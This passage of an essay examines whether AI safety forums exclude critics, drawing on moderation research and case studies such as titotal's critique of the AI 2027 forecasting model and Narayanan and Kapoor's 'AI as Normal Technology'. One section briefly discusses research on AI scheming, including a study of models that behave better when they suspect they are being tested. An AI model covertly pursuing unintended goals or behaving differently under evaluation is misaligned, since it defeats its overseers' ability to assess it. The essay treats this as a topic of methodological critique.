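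That link rests on only twelve removal rates and on answers about imagined posts. ChangeMyView, which exists to host disagreement, had the highest removal rate, at 41.5%, so a high rate does not necessarily mean a community is intolerant. People were also much more willing to support a minority view than to voice it, and said they would upvote 53.3% of the minority opinions they would not post themselves. A sceptical post on the EA Forum might therefore get upvotes from readers who would not have written it.

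*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, in which filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved. The filter targeted insults, not dissent, so the result may not apply to filtering out critics. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a randomised Facebook experiment, run with a racial justice organisation, in which the stance of the visible comments changed how other users responded to a post. If this applies to AI safety forums, turning away a few critics could also affect readers who never see their comments.

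This evidence gives reason to expect some bias against critics on AI safety forums, even from moderators who mean to be fair. The Ravelry result suggests that the bias may be smaller than critics believe.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

LessWrong sends refused writers a short standard explanation. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such messages in *Who, Why, and How*, which examined 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They measured two bad outcomes, "self-censorship" (a sharp and unusual drop in posting) and "resistance" (continued rule-breaking).

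Users were most likely to censor themselves after a message from a shared moderator-team account and least likely after one from a bot, with an average gap of 8.5 percentage points in the estimated probability. Messages from individual moderators had nearly as strong an effect as those from team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot as applying a rule, but see a team as judging them and leaving them no one to appeal to. Over half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as too little karma, which are easier to accept than criticism of one's writing. The gap still remained within each type of violation, but it was modest for formatting errors.

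When moderators removed posts for poor quality, users tended to resist more when the message was more elaborate. Resistance rose with elaboration about four times as steeply as it did for account problems. When the problem was formatting, which users can easily fix, reasoned explanations were associated with less resistance. These are correlations, and moderators may write longer messages to people who are already being difficult. Most users never broke the rules again, whatever the message.

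Evidence from Wikipedia seems to contradict the finding about bots. Halfaker and colleagues found that reverted newcomers were even less likely to stay if the editor or bot had used an automated tool, though the estimate is very imprecise. One explanation is that the tools discouraged conversation. When a reverted newcomer tried to discuss the decision, people using Huggle, a program for judging edits at high speed, replied 7% of the time, while those who reverted by hand replied 56% to 67% of the time, depending on the year.

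In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) tested different wordings of the notices that Wikipedia sent to newcomers after rejecting their work. The best approach depended on why people had joined. A notice that works for a student hoping to enter AI safety may therefore work poorly for a visiting sceptic.

LessWrong's notices come from a team, as did the Reddit messages after which users withdrew most. The notices usually concern quality, and on Reddit, longer messages about quality were associated with more resistance. A link to the argument a critic missed gives them more to act on than being told that their post is muddled. The studies suggest that a short, specific reason and a moderator who replies would keep more critics than a longer template, but not that reasons alone would undo the effect of having a post refused.

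### How far the results transfer

News sites and large subreddits have millions of users, few of whom know one another. LessWrong's regulars recognise one another's names, which could make them kinder to a familiar dissenter and harsher to a stranger. Some LessWrong users' votes also count more than others', whereas the news-site study counted each vote equally.

Wikipedia also differs from AI safety forums in purpose. Its editors and well-meaning newcomers both want to improve articles, and most rejections of those newcomers came from misunderstandings of the rules. A critic of the AI risk argument may understand a forum's rules but dispute the argument's premise. ChangeMyView is closer in purpose to AI safety forums, but its moderators are unusually careful and its members have agreed to hear objections.

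The largest difference between Reddit and AI safety forums is what people disagree about. Reddit's users mostly divide into political camps, which people join as much for identity as for evidence. The dispute over AI risk is mainly about forecasts and causes. This might make moderators fairer, because they can point to a specific mistake, but it might also make bias harder to notice, because a moderator who rejects a claim as confused can sincerely believe that politics played no part. The results support a guess about the direction of any bias on the forums, but measuring its size would require data from the forums themselves.

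### Running the Reddit design on LessWrong

Removed text is usually hard to get. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) calls it technically infeasible to collect at a large scale on Reddit, and Srinivasan and colleagues needed moderators' help to get it. LessWrong's public log of refusals makes this much easier. The table shows how the steps Huang and colleagues used could be applied to LessWrong.

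| Step on Reddit | Version for LessWrong | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collect removed comments | Take refused first posts and comments from the log, and accepted ones from the site | Many refusals concern AI-written text, so researchers should analyse these separately |
| Estimate each user's politics from language and networks | Rate each text from 0 (AI poses negligible risk) to 100 (catastrophe is almost certain) | Newcomers have no network on the site, so only the text is available |
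| Estimate each moderator's politics | Use the moderators' own estimates of the risk | The team is small and mostly worried about AI |
| Match users and compare later posting | Check whether refused critics submit again less often than similar critics whose work got through | The log omits authors' names, so the team would have to supply account records |
| Simulate unbiased removals | Recalculate the share of critics if moderators treated both sides alike | The answer depends on how raters grade quality |

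Comparing moderators with one another is the hardest step. If the team recorded who handled each submission, and whoever was on duty took the next one in the queue, chance would decide which critics got a moderator more worried about AI risk. Researchers could then check whether the more worried moderators rejected critical texts more often, relative to their rejections of other texts. If the moderators all hold similar views, this comparison will show nothing, and the study would have to compare critics with believers instead.

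*Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, by Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, proposes two formal tests for that comparison and applies them to YouTube. "Independence" requires the same refusal rate for both sides. "Separation" requires the same rate among texts that give equal grounds for refusal. Only separation can distinguish a viewpoint filter from a quality filter, and testing for it requires quality ratings from graders in both camps who don't know the moderators' decisions.

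In 2023, LessWrong received about 11.5 comments a day from newcomers and refused 78% of them. Suppose 15% of the comments disputed the AI risk argument, 45% accepted it and the rest were about something else. If LessWrong refused 85% of the critical comments and 78% of the accepting ones, researchers would need about 300 critical comments and 900 accepting ones, or six months of submissions, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The separation test would need more comments, because quality ratings are noisy.

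A gap of that size would matter because it would reduce critics' share of the newcomers' comments about AI risk from 25% before review to about 19% after it. Researchers could run the independence test on public data, without the team's permission.

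## What is lost and gained when criticism circulates elsewhere

A critique that LessWrong's moderators turn away can still appear in a journal, a magazine or a blog, where forum members can read it. Even an exact count of the critics refused would therefore not show how much is lost. Whether publication elsewhere is good enough depends on how much contact a community needs with its critics, and philosophers disagree about that.

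### How much contact criticism needs

The philosopher of science Helen Longino argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, which a community often shares without noticing. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she gives four conditions under which criticism can expose such assumptions. The community needs recognised venues for criticism. Its members' beliefs must change over time in response to that criticism. Critics and members must share some public standards. Finally, they must treat one another as roughly equal in intellectual authority, allowing for differences in competence, so that no view prevails because its holders have more power.

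By Longino's criteria, the forums do well on venues and on public standards, since LessWrong's rules are unusually explicit. They do worse on equality because their votes are weighted and LessWrong expects newcomers to know the Sequences. On her account, a journal article gives a venue to a critic whom a forum has refused, but it corrects nothing on that forum until someone there responds.

Kevin Zollman's computer models give a reason to want some distance between researchers. In "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), simulated researchers choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate they have to discover. They use whichever method they currently think is better and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. When everyone sees every result, an early run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop a new method that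 is actually better, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. When each researcher hears from only a few others, some keep testing the new method. These sparser networks take longer to settle on a method, but they settle on the better one more often.

Suppose the old method works half the time and the new one 60% of the time, and that researchers drop the new one if it succeeds in 40% or fewer of their trials. If three teams pool 30 trials, they have about a 2% chance of dropping the better method. If each team runs ten trials without sharing results, the chance that all three drop it is about 0.5%. But there is a 42% chance that at least one team drops it, and that team won't discover its mistake until it talks to the others.

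Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning there are few researchers, little data and a small difference between the methods. Forecasting AI is hard in this sense, so Zollman's result gives some support to critics who work out their case away from the forums. It doesn't support permanent separation, because the researchers in his models stay connected, if only through other people.

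C. Thi Nguyen, in "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles" (2020), distinguishes two ways people can fail to learn from outsiders. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear other voices, perhaps by accident, while members of an echo chamber may hear them but have learned to distrust them. Contact with a good critique can burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber, because members who expect outsiders to be hostile or dishonest will treat an angry critique as confirmation.

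This gives a rough test for the forums. If they are bubbles, we would expect members to answer a strong critique seriously once it reaches them, and if they are echo chambers, we would expect members to respond mainly by questioning the critic's motives. The same test applies to critics who dismiss everything from the forums because of who wrote it.

### titotal and the AI 2027 model

titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* on a personal blog and copied it to both forums. titotal is a computational physicist and does not identify as a rationalist. The critique dealt with one part of *AI 2027*, the model that its authors used to estimate when AI could do the work of a company's best programmers far faster and more cheaply.

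One version of the model extrapolated measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The model started with tasks of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. In the scenario that the forecasters gave about a 40% probability, this length first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

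titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. The doubling times add up to 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on, and the sum never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The starting point hardly matters. An AI that could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds would need 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes, which would take it about 44 months. It would then master tasks of every greater length in the one remaining month. The model treated the figure of 10% as certain, although few of its inputs mattered more.

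titotal also drew six curves that could each claim some support from the data. They put the arrival of superhuman programmers anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them and offered no rival forecast, but advised people to make plans that would survive great uncertainty.

The AI 2027 authors responded quickly, with the $500 payment and the promised corrections. Other regulars also took the critique seriously. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the EA Forum, praised it highly. Its author had already tried the model's code and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero, but still thought that flawed models had practical uses. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the detailed work, though he objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. By Nguyen's test, an echo chamber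 would not have responded this way.

Commenting under the critique, one LessWrong user concluded that the model's technical details were adjustable settings chosen to support its authors' intuitions. Habryka answered that readers should see the modelling as a check that the authors' wider view was consistent with reasonable assumptions, rather than as the source of that view. Lifland considered adding a warning that the forecast relied on judgment as well as trends. Readers outside the rationalist community would have needed this warning most, but he hesitated because he feared they would then dismiss the forecast as useless. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

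The effect on the forecast was larger than the first reply suggested. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one median estimate from August 2027 to November 2029. With Lifland's settings, the team's new model from December 2025 put superhuman programmers 3.25 to 5 years later than the old one had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes about two years of the 5-year figure to how the old model handled AI speeding up its own development. That part contained a bug and did not account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out.

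titotal had criticised the same part because, run backwards, it contradicted the forecasters' own estimates of how much AI was already helping. In their first reply, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote that they had not had time to study this section closely and would probably not get to it, since it mostly concerned the old version. Nobody can say how much sooner they would have found the problem if they had. But the team reported that improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, so careful readers could have found much of the trouble without waiting for events.

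Since then, the scenario has held up better than the model. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by the middle of the year, the team judged the world to be moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The scenario's main errors included its predictions about public attention to AI and a consolidation of Chinese AI projects, which has not happened. titotal was right about the model, but anyone who took the critique as a reason to expect slow progress has been wrong so far.

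The team now accepts some of titotal's doubts about the method. In the mid-2026 update, it says that extrapolating task lengths has huge weaknesses, partly because people disagree about whether the trend accelerates and partly because nobody knows what length would count as full automation. It now gives most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

A simple version of that forecast makes it easier for critics to check the result and see which number to dispute. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speedup of 2 times and a speedup of 20 times at full automation, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speedup were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give 44 months.

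The correction probably reached far fewer people than the forecast did. The team had reported almost a million visitors to the scenario's website within weeks, and titotal knew of people who had based life decisions on the forecast. Even a good argument on the forums does little to inform people who saw only the video.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argue that new methods spread only as fast as companies redesign their work, regulators gain confidence and people learn new habits. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around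 them.

They also doubted the step in the AI risk argument where a badly misguided system is given control over something important, because a company would normally want to see it behave reliably in less important settings first. For the remaining dangers they preferred ordinary precautions, such as monitoring, audits and defences that limit the damage, to keeping powerful AI in a few hands.

In July 2025 Scott Alexander answered the essay outside the forums, on the AI Futures Project's blog. His reply, "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", argued that people were adopting AI faster than such limits should allow and that AI able to do AI research would not have to wait for slow institutions. In November the two camps published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more capable systems arrived, and that such systems would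 not be normal if they arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid escalation in AI research.

One reader cited this collaboration in a comment on Transformer's article about insularity, as evidence that the field was more open than the article suggested. It is good evidence that these two teams were open, but weaker evidence about forum users, since the exchange ran through a university institute, a blog and a magazine. Zollman's models suggest that working outside the forums might be an advantage, because Narayanan and Kapoor developed a complete alternative before they had to defend each part of it to people who believed the opposite.

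The joint essay mostly clarified the disagreement, and the camps still differed over how soon very capable AI would come. Since then, progress in AI capabilities has favoured the *AI 2027* team's view. Adoption has also been fast in places. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years. In an April 2026 survey, the company's staff estimated that AI made their coding about four times as fast. Adoption in these cases has been much quicker than the spread of electric motors through factories. But one company's revenue is a poor measure of how far the wider economy has changed, and the claim about decades will take years to test.

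### Apes, accidents and missing replies

"Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. The paper compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. Individual episodes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water" and "bird" near a swan, had impressed researchers. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, he found that Nim was often copying or responding to his teachers' signs.

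Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming risked the same mistakes because it relied too much on striking anecdotes, described systems in terms of human desires and beliefs, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They did not conclude that the danger was imaginary, and they recommended better experiments, including proper controls. For instance, an experiment that gives a model a conflicting goal needs a comparison without that goal.

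The effect of this critique is harder to trace. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, published a study that used specific covert actions as a stand-in for scheming and examined whether models behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. Both choices address worries of the kind Summerfield and colleagues raised, but the study was probably well under way when the critique appeared. The critique contains no dated forecast, so later events can't show whether it was right. Ignoring it would be a serious loss for researchers, because bad experiments could either exaggerate scheming or lead sceptics to dismiss real scheming.

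"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", a 2020 workshop paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, seems to have had less effect. Raji is known for auditing AI systems for bias. The paper responds to a widely cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which described accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents and argued that a designer's intentions are too narrow a starting point, because failures also depend on operators, the organisation using the system, and people who never chose to deal with it.

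This is an AI ethics critique addressed to safety researchers and framed in terms of their best-known agenda, yet it does not seem to have drawn a substantial reply on the forums, most likely because few users came across it. That would be a bubble in Nguyen's sense, and it would not have required any moderator to reject the critique. The critique matters even to people who care only about extinction, because a company's decision to skip a safety test can be as dangerous as a fault in the system.

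### Why some critiques get answers

The four cases differ in more than quality.

| Critique | Who was expected to reply | How a reader could check it | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| titotal | The team that maintained the model | Run the code | Corrections and a later median |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The best-known writers with a rival forecast | Watch how fast AI spreads, over many years | A reply and a joint essay |
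| Summerfield and colleagues | Several research groups | Repeat experiments with better controls | No change clearly due to it |
| Raji and Dobbe | Nobody in particular | Study incidents case by case | Little or no reply |

The two critiques with an obvious opponent got direct replies, and the one whose objections a reader could check in an afternoon had the clearest effect. Four hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, but the pattern fits Longino's requirement of shared standards, because believers and sceptics can agree on what counts as a bug. A critic who says a field is asking the wrong question has no such common ground, and nobody in particular is embarrassed by not replying.

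Critics can partly avoid this problem by criticizing a named target, although doing so would rule out some of the most important objections. Forums could address the rest by asking a regular member to write a response to one outside critique a month and inviting the critic to reply. That would provide the uptake Longino asks for without changing any rules for new users.

Later events can also make a critique look stronger than it was. In 2025 Yudkowsky complained on LessWrong that moderate voices at Open Philanthropy had accepted Cotra's biological anchors report, whose median for transformative AI was 2050, and said that its error was now plain even to others. One user replied that people who had not seen the error at the time should give credit for a correct prediction but ignore later claims that the error had been obvious. Another answered that people can still learn what to look for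 from a reasoning mistake they recognize in hindsight.

Both points apply to Jennifer Lin's prize-winning critique of the same report. The designs she doubted would scale have gone much further than her doubts suggested. But her objection that the report's upper limit lacked a solid foundation was about the argument, and rapid progress doesn't answer it. Forum members would be wrong to dismiss that objection because her doubts about scaling have fared poorly.

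### The case for a selective forum

The moderators' case begins with Yudkowsky's 2009 LessWrong essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die by Pacifism". He argued that online communities usually die from too little moderation and seldom from too much. One tiresome person arrives, members think it would be intolerant to exclude them, and the discussion gets slightly worse. The best contributors have other things to do, so they leave first, which makes the discussion worse again. By the time everyone agrees to act, the people worth keeping have gone. This is also evaporative cooling, but the cause is lax moderation.

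Yudkowsky added that academics underestimate how much exclusion protects their own discussions. A physics seminar can be open and tolerant because admissions offices, hiring committees and journals have already kept out nearly everyone who would ruin it. A website has none of these barriers, so its moderators have to do the filtering. On this view, when LessWrong rejects a professor's first post, it is applying a cruder version of the filter that already protects the professor's own department.

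Habryka developed the argument in 2025 during the dispute that led to Said Achmiz's ban. He wrote that every discussion space excludes most positions, and that what matters is whether a functioning space exists at all. He argued that persistent, unpleasant commenters can silence more people than any moderation policy, and doubted that voting alone could prevent this. He also pointed out that people who want unmoderated discussion can find it elsewhere on the internet.

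Repeated introductory arguments do this damage even when every newcomer is polite. If LessWrong's regulars had spent 15 minutes answering each of the nine or so comments that moderators rejected every day in 2023, it would have taken them about 820 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. The people best able to answer would have been the ones other critics most wanted to argue with. After explaining ten times why a machine might resist being switched off, they would probably stop replying, even to a newcomer with a new objection.

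Shared background also allows more detailed discussion. The discussion of titotal's critique could go straight to curves and parameters because nobody had to explain why the date mattered. A reader of Transformer made a more sweeping version of this argument, saying that every fast-moving field exists in a cultural bubble and that outside interference would stop its progress.

That goes too far, since physicists made rapid progress in the twentieth century while publishing their disputes in journals. The narrower case is still strong. A forum with no standards would give rejected critics a place to post but few readers worth having, and critics who can publish elsewhere lose less by being rejected than the forum would lose by collapsing.

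The weak point is the assumption that moderators can recognise a tiresome argument without being influenced by its conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that a community with truly abusive moderators is probably not worth saving, and that people allege such abuse more often than it occurs. That may be true of deliberate abuse, but the studies of Reddit found bias in moderators who held fairly ordinary views. Academic journals also have some protection that LessWrong lacks, because they can send a paper to reviewers in another department or country. At LessWrong, one small team, most of whom are worried about AI, judges every newcomer.

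In the same 2025 dispute, a long-standing member told Habryka that people don't need to have a moderator's tastes to use the same website, and asked for clear rules. The member feared that a vague rule against social punishment would also discourage honest negative opinions. Clear rules would help outside critics too, particularly if they specified what counts as having answered the existing arguments.

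### Hanson's observation about outsiders

Sending critics elsewhere lowers the quality of their criticism. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* begins with the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs tend to develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders seldom bother to learn. The outsiders therefore attack the belief's general plausibility rather than the insiders' specific arguments. Quintin Pope, who knew the language, wrote his post to address those arguments.

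Outsiders can reasonably dismiss AI risk arguments without studying them, because most small groups that predict the end of the world have been wrong and nobody has time to study the reasoning of each one. But insiders see that these critics haven't addressed the arguments that persuaded insiders, and conclude that the critics have no answer. Both sides can go on like this for years without being foolish. The hardest tests of the specific arguments then come only from the few people who learned the insiders' vocabulary and still disagree, such as Pope and titotal.

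Reading AI safety writing is not enough to learn its language. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson described a misunderstanding with Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Hanson had read one of Christiano's essays as saying that the usual difficulty of getting an agent to act in someone else's interest becomes disastrous when the agent is very clever. Economists have studied that difficulty for decades, and Hanson replied that their work does not show it getting worse with cleverer agents. Christiano answered that he had not been making that argument, which baffled Hanson, who had by then debated AI with Yudkowsky for more than ten years. A professor new to the debate would have had much less chance of identifying the claim in dispute.

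Hanson wanted both sides to share the burden. He asked people worried about AI whether they would still expect human-level AI soon if they knew only what the field looked like from outside, whether their reasoning ought to convince people who don't work on AI, and what share of those who agreed with them did so for the same reasons. Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, wrote that he had once been part of the conversation as a relative sceptic, but that nobody in it seemed to have engaged with him for years.

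Some of the views the forums missed by losing touch with him would have misled them. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and saw nothing special about the current boom. He compared building a safety field so early to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. That advice now looks bad, because safety researchers who followed it would have been starting their field as AI began to take over programming at the companies that build it.

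Hanson's argument about the shape of progress has held up better. He expected AI to advance through many modest improvements rather than one sudden leap, because most innovation does. The trends that the *AI 2027* team extrapolates have so far been fast but fairly steady, and its December 2025 model gave a lower chance of a very rapid takeoff than its predecessor had. If the debate had kept him involved, participants could have tested his claim about steady progress separately from his claim about centuries-long timelines as evidence arrived.

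His question about shared reasons would also be easy to answer. A forum could ask its members which step of the AI risk argument convinces them most and which they find weakest. If the answers varied widely, an outside critic who refuted one version would persuade only some members, and the rest could honestly say that the critic had not addressed their reasons.
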